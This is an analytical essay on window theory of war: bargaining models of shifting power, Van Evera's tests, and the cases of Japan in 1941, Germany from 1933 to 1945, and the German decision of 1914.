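Uncertainty about how far a rival will rise may make war less likely, unlike uncertainty about whether it is secretly arming, which can alarm a government. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a modelling paper, assumes that states don't know how power will shift and must estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in its model, but fewer than in models where states foresee the shift. In Fearon's example, a declining state that expected its rival's chance of winning to reach 0.55 would keep the peace, even if the true figure turned out to be 0.6.

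### What the models leave out

In all the versions with a fixed shift, the winner of a war keeps its gains for good, but real victories are often less final. A defeated state may rebuild its army within a decade, so a preventive war may only delay the shift in power, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one. The models also leave out third states.

Bargaining models also usually treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows how a divided government could start a war that was bad for the country. The ruling faction may expect that winning a war would improve its chances of staying in power. If so, it may prefer a large share of what is left after the fighting to a smaller share of what peace would preserve. Its opponents could offer it the same large share in return for peace, but it couldn't trust them to keep that promise once they were in office.

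Most of the models also assume that peace is free, although deterring a rival can be expensive. Suppose two states have equal shares of the prize and equal chances of winning a war, and that arming against the other costs one of them 0.3 every period. Armed peace is worth 2 to that state over the long run. A war that costs 2 and ends the need to arm is worth 3, so the state does better by fighting even though the balance of power isn't changing. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. A war fought for this reason could easily be mistaken for window-jumping.

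Some states also seem to fight when, according to the models, they have reason to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will keep the peace, yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Whether a state counts as rising depends largely on which trend one considers. Japan's power had grown for decades, but Van Evera counts it as a declining state by 1941 because of the oil embargo. We can't tell from a model of shifting power which of these trends Japan's leaders had in mind.

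Fearon thinks that fear of decline probably makes a government more willing to risk war, and so makes war more likely in combination with other causes, such as private information. This modest claim is close to the weak form of window theory.

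## How windows are said to lead to war, and Van Evera's tests

Bargaining models show why governments that understand each other perfectly might still fail to agree when power is shifting. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera discusses some of the same problems but adds haste, secrecy and mistakes, which the models mostly leave out. He describes seven paths from a window to war.

The most direct way a window can lead to war is preventive attack, in which the declining state goes to war before it gets weaker. In 1870 Prussia's chief of staff wanted to fight France before French army reforms took effect. France's war minister wanted to fight before Prussia improved its rifles and copied a French rapid-fire gun. Each man thought time favoured the other side, and they can't both have been right about the overall balance.

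A window can also make diplomacy riskier, because leaders who fear a worse war later take more chances. They may treat a crisis as a test of their rival's intentions. A briefing paper for Japan's leaders in September 1941 argued that if the United States refused Japan's terms, the refusal would show that the Americans aimed to bring Japan to its knees. This was a poor test, since the United States might have refused only because it objected to the terms.

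Van Evera gives four reasons why the rising state may fail to buy peace with concessions.

One way windows are said to lead to war is by making states distrust agreements, which is Fearon's commitment problem. In the 1930s Arab leaders in Palestine doubted the value of a settlement with the Zionists, partly because they feared the Zionists would break it once the Jewish population had grown. The Zionist leader David Ben-Gurion later agreed with their reasoning.

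Windows also lead governments to expect war, which strengthens any other reason they have to strike early. A rising state may attack because it fears a preventive attack. A declining state may fear that its rival will exploit a later moment of weakness. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that he had to attack Poland because the Poles would attack Germany if it ever moved against France.

A rising state has reason to hide its grievances until it is strong enough to act on them. In 1895 Japan's Baron Hayashi advised his country to keep quiet, lull other states' suspicions and build up its strength until its chance came. Hiding grievances makes war more likely because other states can't settle a dispute they don't know about, and they may form an alliance too late to deter an attack.

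Short windows also rush diplomacy. In 1939 Stalin wanted bases in Finland before Germany turned east, and the Soviet Union attacked soon after talks began. Van Evera thinks that the Finns did not realise they faced war and that with more time they would probably have conceded enough to avoid it. If Fearon is right that Finland feared further demands, extra time might not have helped.

The remaining path begins after power has shifted. The state that has risen wants privileges to match its new strength, and the state that has fallen refuses, partly because it fears that one concession will lead to another. Before the First World War, Germans argued that their country's power entitled it to a larger empire, and the other powers refused. Including this path makes the theory harder to refute. A window mainly gives the declining state a reason to attack, but on this path the risen state pushes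 for change, so a war started by either side could count in the theory's favour.

### When windows favour peace

Windows sometimes help keep the peace. A rising state wants to put off war, and the dispute may fade while it waits. A declining state may settle while it still has something to bargain with, even if its rival might break the agreement later. Like Levy, Van Evera expects windows to be less dangerous when the declining state can find allies or rebuild its strength. He adds that they matter less when the two states have little to fight over.

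The ease of conquest also affects whether a shift in power leads to war. Suppose a state goes from having half as many troops as its rival to having twice as many. If an attacker can win with less than twice the defender's forces, the change turns a potential victim into a potential conqueror. But if an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, neither state can conquer the other before or after the change, so the rival has little reason to strike before it.

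The United States in November 1941 is an example of a rising state that tried to delay a war but met objections from its allies. The historian Louis Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War* that the head of the US Army's war plans division argued that even a temporary peace with Japan would give the army time to complete its defences in the Philippines. Officials drafted a temporary agreement, but China protested bitterly, Churchill supported the protest, and the United States never made the offer.

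Van Evera thinks that windows favour peace only under rare conditions and far more often accompany policies that risk war. He gives no count to support this, and his survey of thirty wars could not provide one because it leaves out windows that closed peacefully.

### How he tested the theory

Instead of testing whether war is more common where windows are larger, Van Evera tested four predictions about how governments should think and behave on the way to war:

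- States that face a large window, or think they do, should be more likely than other states to attack, make threats, distrust agreements and rush diplomacy.
- The same state should do these things more when its window is large than when it is small, and should hide its grievances while it is still rising.
- Officials should explain such policies by pointing to the shift in power.
- Officials who see a larger window should argue for tougher policies than officials who see a smaller one.

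Van Evera looked for this behaviour in Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54. He chose cases with good records and windows that changed in size over time. The German and Japanese windows were also unusually large. He gives more weight to a successful prediction if no other theory makes it.

Many social scientists would object to this design. They advise researchers to study cases of peace as well as war, to avoid cases in which the supposed cause is unusually strong, and not to test a theory on the cases that suggested it. Van Evera admits that his case studies "break them all", but argues that extreme cases allow stronger tests because a theory makes clearer predictions about them. This defence is reasonable up to a point. If Japan's leaders had faced a huge window and never mentioned it, that would have counted heavily against the theory. But we can learn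 little from huge windows about the effect of ordinary ones, and Van Evera himself thinks that large windows are rare.

In *War and Peace*, Levy (2017) separates three questions that he thinks need different methods: why war keeps recurring, why war and peace vary, and why particular wars began. Van Evera's hypothesis is about why war and peace vary, but his case studies are better suited to explaining particular wars.

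In a 2001 review, the political scientist Allan Stam thought that Van Evera's book succeeded in setting out its hypotheses but was less successful in testing them. *Must War Find a Way?* (Betts 1999) concentrates on the book's claim that war is more likely when it looks easy. That claim also matters for windows, because the size of a window depends on how easy conquest is.

### Japan in 1941

Japan secretly began a large naval build-up in 1937, and the United States did not respond in earnest until France fell in 1940. In the spring of 1941 the United States moved a quarter of its fleet to the Atlantic, which helped give Japan a brief lead in the Pacific. Van Evera reports that Japanese planners thought they had a chance of victory if their whole navy was at least half the size of the American navy. They expected it to be 70 per cent of the American navy's size in late 1941, 50 per cent in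 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

The oil embargo made the timetable much tighter. On 26 July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. The resulting embargo cut off 80 per cent of the oil Japan needed, according to Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009). Japanese leaders differed on how long their stocks would last. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, thought the fleet could fight for a year and a half. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's planning board, said in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, spoke of two years. He feared that Japan would become a third-class nation if it "just sat tight".

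Nagano first used the oil shortage as an argument for peace. In Morton's account, he doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in the time it had, and he advised the Emperor to abandon the alliance with Germany and reach an agreement with the United States. By 3 September he was arguing that Japan had a chance of winning now but would lose it by waiting. Three days later he spoke at a conference before the Emperor, and a translation survives as *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*. He warned that Japan's military power was shrinking as its stocks ran down, but he was describing Japan's position if diplomacy failed and war was inevitable. The window made delay harmful to Japan, but a quick settlement would also have avoided the delay.

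Japanese leaders' support for war seems to have depended partly on what they expected to happen if they waited. On 1 November Nagano put the chance of an American attack at about 50 per cent if Japan did not move first, and the army's vice-chief of staff thought war unavoidable. The finance minister, Okinori Kaya, and the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, disagreed, and Van Evera notes that this was why they opposed war. This is some of the best evidence for the theory in the Japanese case, because all these men knew about the oil shortage, but only those who expected a later war had a strong reason to fight at once.

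### Was Japan's decision rushed?

Van Evera argues that the window hurried Japan into a careless decision. The *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941* committed Japan to decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October. On 23 October the army's chief of staff said the leaders couldn't spend four or five days on further study. A week later two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days, even if they had to meet all night. As far as Van Evera can tell, these conferences never seriously examined whether Japan could win.

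Other accounts describe a slower process. The leaders let their October deadline pass, and when Tojo became prime minister on 18 October the Emperor told him to reconsider the whole policy. Morton describes almost continuous meetings from then until 5 November on every aspect of Japan's position. Record writes of months of agonised debate. The decision in November was much the same as the one in September, so a few more days would probably not have changed it.

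Lack of time may not have been the main obstacle to a deal with the United States either. On 12 October Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye, Tojo's predecessor, met four ministers. Records published by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, show that the foreign minister argued an agreement was still possible. In Van Evera's account, Tojo, then war minister, opposed exploring a compromise because it would take too long. Morton writes instead that Tojo refused because a deal would require concessions in China. If Morton is right, a longer window would have helped only if the army had changed its mind about China.

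### Rival explanations of Japan's decision

China is also central to Record's explanation of the war, which he attributes to Japanese pride and the threat of economic ruin. The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from both China and Indochina, and he thinks no self-respecting Japanese leader could have accepted this. On this view, coercion caused Japan's decline, which Japan could have stopped by giving in. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom HistoryNet quotes, considers the decision for war rational compared with the alternatives.

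Record's explanation still contains part of window theory. He argues that concessions would have left Japan dependent on American goodwill, with nothing to stop the United States from demanding Manchuria and even Korea next. Tojo had a similar fear, warning in September that the United States would use an agreement to gain strength and then attack. Japan's leaders therefore had two reasons to reject a deal. They valued their empire in China, and they didn't trust the United States to stop at China. It is hard to tell from the historical evidence which mattered more.

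Roosevelt may not have intended to open such a large window. According to Record, he planned to keep some oil flowing, but officials who favoured a harder line refused every licence and so turned the freeze into a complete embargo. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and followed from a long-standing policy. If Record is right, a government can open a window for a rival without meaning to.

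Japan was also preparing for war before the embargo. More than three weeks before Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, the *Decision Reached Following the Imperial Conference of July 2, 1941* called for completing preparations for war against Britain and America. The army had wanted to expand into Southeast Asia since at least 1936. The embargo therefore can't explain why Japan wanted an empire there, though it may explain why Japan fought for one in 1941.

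Van Evera argues that Japan might never have attacked if it had waited until the spring of 1942. Its plan for war depended on a German victory, which by then looked much less likely. This is a good answer to the objection that windows affect only the timing of wars, but it rests on a guess about what Japan's leaders would have done a few months later.

The window also does not explain why Japan's leaders thought war would help. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned about two months beforehand that a long war would exhaust Japan. Mueller cites Warner Schilling's judgement that Japan relied on a vague, unexamined hope that the United States would seek a compromise peace. Van Evera lists extreme nationalism, the advantage of surprise and an underestimate of America's will to fight as other causes. He thinks they are too weak on their own to explain an attack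 on a country with ten times Japan's industrial power. But the underestimate probably deserves more weight than he gives it. If Japan's leaders had expected the Americans to fight on for years, they would have had much less reason to believe 1941 was a good time to attack.

### Germany from 1933 to 1945

In the German case, Van Evera compares window theory with a rival explanation, Hitler's ideology. He begins with arms spending. Britain and France together spent about six times as much as Germany in 1930 and about twice as much in 1933. Germany overtook them in 1935, and in 1937 and 1938 it spent about twice as much as the two combined. Its lead was unlikely to last, because Britain and France had about one and a half times its industrial capacity and were rearming too.

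Annual spending is only a rough measure of military strength, since armies fight with weapons built up over many years. But the figures show a change in direction, and Van Evera uses them to identify the first two of five windows he thinks shaped Hitler's policy.

| Who had the window | Why it was closing | What Hitler did |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France against Germany, 1933–35 | Germany was rearming | Hid his aims and spoke of peace |
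| Germany against Britain and France, 1938–43 | Britain and France were rearming | Attacked Poland in 1939, and France and the Low Countries in 1940 |
| Germany against Britain, 1940 | Britain was recovering from its army's loss of equipment at Dunkirk | Pressed on with the war, which led to the Battle of Britain |
| Germany against the Soviet Union, 1941 | The Red Army was recovering from Stalin's purges, and Hitler expected America to enter the war by 1942 | Invaded the Soviet Union |
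| Germany against the United States, December 1941 | American shipping would soon have better defences | Declared war |

Hitler's main ideological goals were to destroy Soviet communism and the Jews of Europe, and to seize land in the east for German settlers. He saw Britain as a possible partner, and conquering France was not a main goal. Van Evera argues that ideology predicts the murder of the Jews, which window theory does not, and that both predict the invasion of the Soviet Union, but that only window theory predicts the wars against France, Britain and the United States. He concludes that windows shaped the direction and order of Hitler's wars more than ideology did.

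One of Van Evera's footnotes weakens this conclusion. In 1939 Hitler said that everything he did was directed against Russia, and that if the Western powers were too blind to see this, he would come to terms with the Russians, defeat the West and then turn on the Soviet Union. Under this plan, the war in the west was a step towards an ideological goal.

Windows may still explain why Hitler took that step first. He argued that France would attack Germany from behind if he invaded the Soviet Union, and that the Red Army was then too weak to threaten Germany while he fought in the west. Ideology seems to explain what Hitler wanted, while windows help to explain the order in which he pursued it.

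Hitler's enemies also influenced the order in which he fought them. Britain and France declared war on Germany in September 1939, so he was already at war with both when he attacked France in 1940. The United States was also fighting an undeclared war with German submarines before he declared war on it. Germany's wars with these countries are therefore weak evidence that windows drew it into wars it would otherwise have avoided.

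The change in Hitler's behaviour over time is better evidence. In 1933 and 1935 he publicly declared Germany's wish for peace. By late 1937, when Germany was outspending Britain and France, he was privately arguing for an aggressive policy, largely because he expected Germany's military superiority to fade. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, said that France should have attacked while Germany was weak, and that Germany had survived by keeping its opponents guessing. Any aggressor might hide its plans while weak and attack once strong, but the argument about fading superiority distinguishes window-jumping from ordinary opportunism.

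Van Evera finds so many German windows that it is hard to see what would have counted against the theory. He identifies one against each of Germany's main rivals between 1938 and 1941, so almost any major attack in that period would have coincided with a window. The test would be stronger if he had also listed the windows that Hitler noticed and ignored. He concedes that neither windows nor ideology explains the attack on Norway in 1940, which he attributes to a first-move advantage.

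Other beliefs pushed Hitler towards war with the Soviet Union. Van Evera's 2018 lecture notes, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, list the Nazis' contempt for the Soviet state and their belief that Germany needed more farmland, alongside the temporary opportunity created by Stalin's purges, which had killed about half the Soviet officer corps. In a study, Record blames the Axis defeat on strategic incompetence, including territorial ambitions far beyond the Axis powers' strength. A government with such beliefs and ambitions might have attacked even without a window.

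Van Evera's book contains another possible explanation for the behavior of Germany and Japan. Monteiro and Debs cite his claim that when conquest looks easy, weak states may attack stronger ones to seize resource-rich territory, as he thinks both countries did. Both feared that an enemy blockade could strangle their economies and wanted an empire that would make them self-sufficient. This would have given them a reason to expand even if the balance of power had been stable.

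### Windows that the attacker opens

Germany and Japan also helped to create the windows they acted on. Germany raised its military spending from 3 per cent of national output in 1933 to 17 per cent in 1938. Japan adopted a programme of expansion in 1936 and began its secret naval build-up the next year. A government that plans a war will usually arm before its victims do, which gives it a lead that shrinks as they catch up. Its officials can then sincerely say that it must fight now or never. Under Van Evera's tests, their statements would count as support for window theory, even if the plan for war came first and produced the window.

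A window that opens for reasons outside the attacker's control is more useful for testing the theory. Germany's victories in the spring of 1940 opened one for Japan in the French and Dutch colonies in Asia. Japan had wanted to expand south for years, but according to Morton, its armed forces had no specific plans before those victories for a war against a coalition of Western powers, and their annual plans for fighting the United States were defensive. Towards the end of 1940 they began to prepare for operations in Southeast Asia. By January 1941 Japanese pilots were photographing the coast of Malaya, and Yamamoto had asked his staff to study an attack on Pearl Harbor.

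## Germany, Russia's railways and the decision of 1914

Germany's window in 1914 came largely from Russian and French decisions. Russia was enlarging its army and, with French money, building railways towards the German border. German generals thought they could still win a major war in 1914 but doubted that they could in 1917. This reasoning is close to what window theory predicts for a declining state, and the theory's advocates rely heavily on the case.

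Germany had been allied with Austria-Hungary since 1879. France and Russia had been allied since the early 1890s, so Germany expected to fight on two fronts in any major war.

### Why the trains mattered

Armies of the time kept most of their wartime soldiers at home as reservists. Before a major campaign, a government had to call these men up, equip them and move them to the frontier by rail, so a country with few railways went to war slowly. The encyclopedia article *Railways (Russian Empire)* (1914-1918-Online, 2014) counts 32 lines that Germany and Austria-Hungary could use to reach the Russian border. Russia had 13, and only 8 could carry trains in both directions at once. Russia needed a month or more to mobilise its troops and move them to the border, at least twice as long as its opponents.

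The German General Staff relied on this delay. Its war plan, usually called the Schlieffen Plan after a former chief of staff, sent most of the army west through Belgium to defeat France in about six weeks. A much smaller force would hold the east until the main army could cross Germany by train and face the Russians.

Suppose Russia needed 30 days to bring up its full strength and Germany needed 42 days to defeat France. Germany's eastern force would face the whole Russian army for 12 days before help came. If new railways in Russian Poland cut Russia's time by 30 per cent, to 21 days, the eastern force would have to hold out for 21 days instead of 12. Germany could leave more troops in the east, but then it might not have enough to advance through Belgium and defeat France.

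### What Germany expected by 1917

Russia was too weak to threaten Germany for several years after Japan defeated it in 1905. Poor harvests left it short of money, and peasant unrest tied down several infantry divisions in the interior (Stevenson 2016, *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*). After 1909 the harvests improved and Russia began to rearm. In 1910 it reorganised its army to reach wartime strength faster. It also moved its peacetime forces back from the western tip of Poland and kept a cautious war plan, but Germany and Austria-Hungary paid more attention to the faster mobilisation. In 1912 Russia adopted a plan to invade both countries at the start of a war.

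In December 1913 Russia and France concluded a railway agreement. Russia could borrow up to 500 million francs a year in Paris for five years if it built the strategic lines the French army wanted. By 1917–18 these lines were expected to let Russia move its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. For this forecast, Stevenson cites two letters from Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, to the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Moltke sent the first in December 1913 and the second on 11 July 1914, during the crisis that led to war, so the forecast reached the man who had to decide. It covered only the journey to the front, so the saving on Russia's whole mobilisation would probably have been smaller than in the example above.

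Both sides saw railways as military assets. Stevenson (1999), in *War by timetable?*, calls the competition a "railway race", and Germany and Austria-Hungary were considering new lines of their own. But the railways were only part of what worried the German General Staff.

| Change | What it would do to the German war plan | When Germany expected it |
|---|---|---|
| French law of 1913 extending military service from two years to three | Give France a larger and better-trained army | 1916 |
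| Belgian army law of 1913 | Strengthen the forts at Liège and Namur, which Germany had to capture quickly | Over the following years |
| Russia's strategic railways | Bring Russian troops to the front sooner | 1917–18 |
| Russia's "Great Programme" for its army | Add men and artillery | 1917–18 |

Russia's Great Programme would have increased the country's military power by about 40 per cent in three years, according to political scientist Jack Snyder's *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (Good Authority, 2014). Russia's parliament gave the programme final approval on 7 July 1914, three days after the German General Staff produced a paper on Russia's growing power.

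Germany also had a temporary advantage in the west. France had called up two groups of conscripts at once in the autumn of 1913 to carry out its new service law, so about two-thirds of its soldiers were new. France also lacked heavy artillery and a good modern rifle. Moltke told Bethmann Hollweg in March 1914 that Germany was in a relatively strong position.

Germany might have kept the window open by buying more arms, but it was finding them hard to pay for. It had financed its army law of 1913 with a one-off wealth tax, which passed only with Socialist votes. Stevenson thinks further arms spending would have been politically much harder for Germany and Austria-Hungary than for Russia, France and Britain.

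### From Sarajevo to a general war

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. He and his fellow conspirators had received their weapons from a secret organisation in Serbia. Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia, but Russia might defend it. Even Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, Austria-Hungary's hawkish chief of staff, would consider a European war only with German backing, which Germany promised on 5 and 6 July.

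Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. It invaded Belgium the next day, and Britain then entered the war.

Once Russia began to mobilise, Germany measured its window in days rather than years. Germany had set aside six weeks to defeat France, and each day it negotiated while Russia mobilised used up part of that time. This explains why Germany hurried after 30 July, but not why it gave Austria-Hungary its support on 5 July, before Russia had begun to mobilise.

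### What German leaders said about waiting

German leaders had been discussing the danger of delay since at least 1912. In November of that year, during a war in the Balkans, Bethmann Hollweg told a committee that if Austria-Hungary had to fight for its position as a great power, Germany must stand beside it. Otherwise, he said, Germany might have to fight later with a weakened Austria as its only partner. His argument concerned an external window, since he feared the decline of an ally rather than of the German army.

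On 8 December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned his leading generals and admirals, having just learned that Britain was likely to oppose Germany in a European war. Moltke said that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better, but the navy was not ready. The historian John Röhl's post *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) describes the outcome as a decision to withdraw the support Germany had promised Austria-Hungary. Germany would put off any general war until it had carried out a large army bill and widened the Kiel Canal for its biggest battleships, in the summer of 1914.

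Because war came that summer, the meeting can look like the first step of a plan, and the German historian Fritz Fischer read it that way. His books of 1961 and 1969 persuaded many people that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. The second argued that Germany had decided on war in 1912 and only postponed it.

The documents don't support Fischer's claim that the meeting planned the war very well. Marc Trachtenberg checked some of Fischer's footnotes in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the origins of the war. Fischer had written that Bethmann Hollweg, who was not at the meeting, accepted its conclusions and saw a need to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. The memorandum Fischer cited, dated 14 December 1912, contains nothing like this. In it the chancellor called the army's and navy's proposals "entirely unfeasible"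 at first sight and forbade any press campaign for them. In 1988 Fischer denied ever having claimed that the meeting planned the war, though his book plainly did claim it. One of the admirals at the meeting complained in his diary that Moltke, the chief of staff, wanted war soon but would not draw the logical conclusion. The meeting is good evidence that Moltke believed in the window, but it does little to show that the government had made a decision.

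Moltke returned to the argument in May 1914, when he told Conrad that any further delay would reduce their chances because they could not compete with Russia in numbers. He also urged Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, to direct policy toward an early war, before Russia finished rearming. Jagow refused. These accounts come from Conrad's memoirs and from a note Jagow wrote later, and both men had reputations to protect. But a General Staff memorandum from that May contains similar reasoning, which was preventive rather than preemptive. The staff thought an attack on Germany was unlikely for the moment, and concluded that Germany should not avoid a conflict, because its prospects of winning quickly were still very good.

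Bethmann Hollweg had resisted such arguments because he did not think a great war would solve Germany's problems. By July he was gloomier. Relations with Russia had worsened, Austria-Hungary seemed to be in deep crisis, and he had received secret reports of naval talks between Russia and Britain. His assistant, Kurt Riezler, recorded him saying that the future belonged to Russia, which was growing and weighing on Germany like a nightmare. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, used Riezler's diary to describe the chancellor's policy as a calculated risk. Some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote the diary's entries for July 1914.

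In 1918 Bethmann Hollweg privately admitted that the war had been "in a certain sense" preventive. He said war had been hanging over Germany and would have come two years later in a more dangerous form, and that the generals had said Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not after two more years. People often quote this as a confession, but it was also an excuse, because by then a war to forestall Russia sounded better than a gamble that had failed. His account is credible mainly because it agrees with what Moltke had been saying before the war.

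### Did Germany seek war, risk it or stumble into it?

Preventive arguments could have affected German policy in very different ways. Germany may have wanted a European war, in which case it would have been disappointed if Russia had backed down. It may have risked one, hoping for an easy victory over Serbia but accepting a wider war if Russia intervened. Or it may have entered a war it did not want because its leaders misread the crisis or lost control of it.

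Fear of decline could move a government from restraint to risk and then to war, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose German leaders assigned a value of 60 to a lasting peace after restraining Austria-Hungary, 80 to Austria-Hungary crushing Serbia while Russia stayed out, −20 to war in 1914, and −100 to war in 1917.

| Chance of war in 1917 if Germany holds back | Value of holding back | Germany should back Austria-Hungary if the chance that Russia stays out is above |
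|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 80% |
| 25% | 20 | 40% |
| 50% | −20 | 0% |

If Germany had no fear of a later war, it would take the risk only when almost sure that Russia would stay out. If it thought a later war as likely as not, it would take the risk even when sure that Russia would fight. In every row, though, it would prefer the easy victory to the war.

German leaders would have sought war only if they thought that even a victory over Serbia would leave Russia growing and a later war likely. On these numbers, they would prefer war in 1914 to such a victory only if they put the chance of war in 1917 after it above about 56 per cent. So historians who say that Germany sought war need to show that its leaders thought diplomatic success would not help, as well as that they feared Russia.

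Dale Copeland makes this stronger claim, arguing in the forum by Jervis and colleagues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because this might be its last good opportunity to fight Russia. The historian Stephen Schuker takes a similar view and defends most of Fischer's reading of the documents. Both think Germany appeared to hesitate at the end of July more to put the blame on Russia than to avoid war. The political scientist Keir Lieber likewise argued in 2007 that German leaders went to war knowingly, but he thought they did so because they wanted to dominate Europe, and that they expected a long war.

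Moltke's own words support Lieber's point about a long war. In 1905 he predicted that a war with France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle", which doesn't fit Fischer's picture of generals who thought their plan could not fail. His doubts are consistent with window theory, which requires a declining state to think its chances are getting worse but not to be confident of winning. But if Moltke expected a long war, a week or two gained by Russia's railways should have mattered less to him than Russia's population and industry.

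Levy has argued that Germany's first choice was a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, its second a continental war, its third a negotiated peace, and its last a war that included Britain. On this view, Germany took a serious risk and relied too much on British neutrality. The historian Fritz Stern thought it beyond dispute that Bethmann Hollweg consciously risked a world war, but saw no evidence that he did so to win control of Europe. Stevenson doubts that Germany rearmed to provoke a general war, though he thinks its leaders were considering this option from at least 1912.

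Some German officials saw Russia's growth as a reason to expect peace. According to Snyder, they thought that Russia and France would avoid a premature war because both would be stronger later. This reasoning applies the logic of window theory to the rising state. Riezler had also written in 1913 that a great war was improbable because governments feared its consequences and the alliances made calculations complicated. *And though this world, with devils filled, should threaten to undo us* argues that such expectations made leaders less aware of the risk in July 1914.

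Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) is the best-known book to spread responsibility for the war more widely. Clark examines Serbia's part in the crisis closely and takes Austria-Hungary's grievances seriously. Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, says the older view that Germany was fully responsible is eroding. A. J. P. Taylor had already come closer to calling the war an accident. His phrase "war by timetable" suggests that military schedules overwhelmed the diplomats.

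Trachtenberg rejects both Fischer's account and Taylor's. He thinks Germany was reacting to Russian military measures more than Fischer allowed, and that France and Russia knew the risks they were running. But he doubts that mobilisation cut short a promising negotiation. Until the last days the continental powers had given little thought to the terms of a settlement, and only the danger of war gave them much reason to compromise. Germany could therefore have waited so long to show interest in a deal because it was bargaining hard, rather than because it wanted war.

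Germany's leaders disagreed about going to war, which makes it difficult to reach a single verdict. Moltke had asked for war before the archduke died, and Jagow had turned him down. Bethmann Hollweg said in June 1914 that a world war would strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple some thrones, which suggests he was not looking for one. A month later he backed a policy that could easily lead to one. The evidence that Germany's leaders knowingly risked war is stronger than the evidence that the government as a whole preferred war to success without it. Although the war that followed was as large as any the strong form of window theory has to explain, the evidence therefore supports the weak form better.

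### Why 1914 looked like a good year to everyone

Russia and France were rising relative to Germany, so they should have wanted to wait. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks why all the continental great powers still saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. He thinks the answer shows the limits of bargaining theory, which does not easily explain how both sides could prefer to fight immediately.

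Part of his answer is that the powers rearmed in bursts, so each could be rising one year and declining the next. They also thought attacking was the best way to defend themselves, which made preventive war look like a solution to their difficulties. Nationalist politics made these dangers worse.

Alliances better explain why Russia and France didn't wait. In earlier crises each had worried about facing Germany alone. In 1914 both were militarily prepared and firmly committed to each other, but neither could be sure that this would last. Russia's prospects in a war could therefore get worse even as its army grew stronger, because it might lose French support. Suppose Russia had a 55 per cent chance of winning beside France in 1914, and by 1917 would have a 65 per cent chance with France but only 30 per cent without it. Russia would then do better by waiting only if it thought France at least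 71 per cent likely to support it in the later crisis.

Giving way over Serbia would also have shifted the balance of power against Russia. Snyder points out that Germany and Austria-Hungary could then have disarmed Serbia, attracted other Balkan allies and tightened their hold on the Turkish Straits, which carried much of Russia's trade. This resembles Fearon's explanation of why Finland refused to give Stalin its islands in 1939. A rising state can usually make concessions safely while it waits, but not if the concessions would stop its rise.

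But a year can look favourable simply because a government feels strong enough to fight, and that alone is not a window, as the case of North Korea in 1950 shows. Much of the evidence on France and Russia concerns their new strength and does not show that they expected to be weaker in 1917. France had sacked its foreign minister in 1905 rather than resist German demands, and Russia had accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1909 because it could not risk a war. By 1912 the French General Staff thought that the two allies could win. In July 1914 Russia's war and navy ministers supported a firm policy, and Stevenson describes them as even enthusiastic about a possible war.

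There is some evidence of a French window. Stevenson suggests that President Raymond Poincaré may have feared that the newly elected, more left-wing parliament would weaken the three-year service law that autumn. But this is a guess about one man's thoughts, and France would still have gained from Russia's Great Programme.

Levy questioned Snyder's premise in an exchange of letters with him, *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (2015). Copeland objects in the Jervis forum that France and Russia did not choose 1914 as the time for war. He argues that they preferred the existing situation or a negotiated settlement, and mobilised only because they rightly believed that Germany would start a war within days. Schuker adds that preventive thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to soldiers, who had little power there. Trachtenberg sees closer parallels between the three governments.

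If Copeland is right, this solves most of the puzzle, because only Germany chose the year. But France and Russia still had to decide whether to stand by Serbia before war was certain, and Snyder's point about alliances helps explain that decision. Russia had reason to stand by Serbia even if it did not think 1914 was the best year for a war, as long as it thought a retreat would leave it with worse choices afterwards.

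### Was the German forecast correct?

The military part of the forecast was mostly sound. Stevenson compares 1914 with 1870, when Prussia and France each thought it was a good time to fight. In 1870 Prussia's advantage was not really shrinking, but by 1914 Germany's had shrunk significantly, and its opponents' plans would have reduced it further.

Russia might not have built the railways or trained the soldiers it planned, though. Its parliament had only just approved the Great Programme when the crisis began, and the country had a poor record of building railways. In the encyclopedia article on Russia's railways, Cvetkovski blames the country's huge territory, weak industry and inconsistent government policy. He adds that outside circumstances defeated the General Staff's railway plan of 1913. Because the war was one of those circumstances, nobody can say how much of the plan Russia would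 have finished by 1917.

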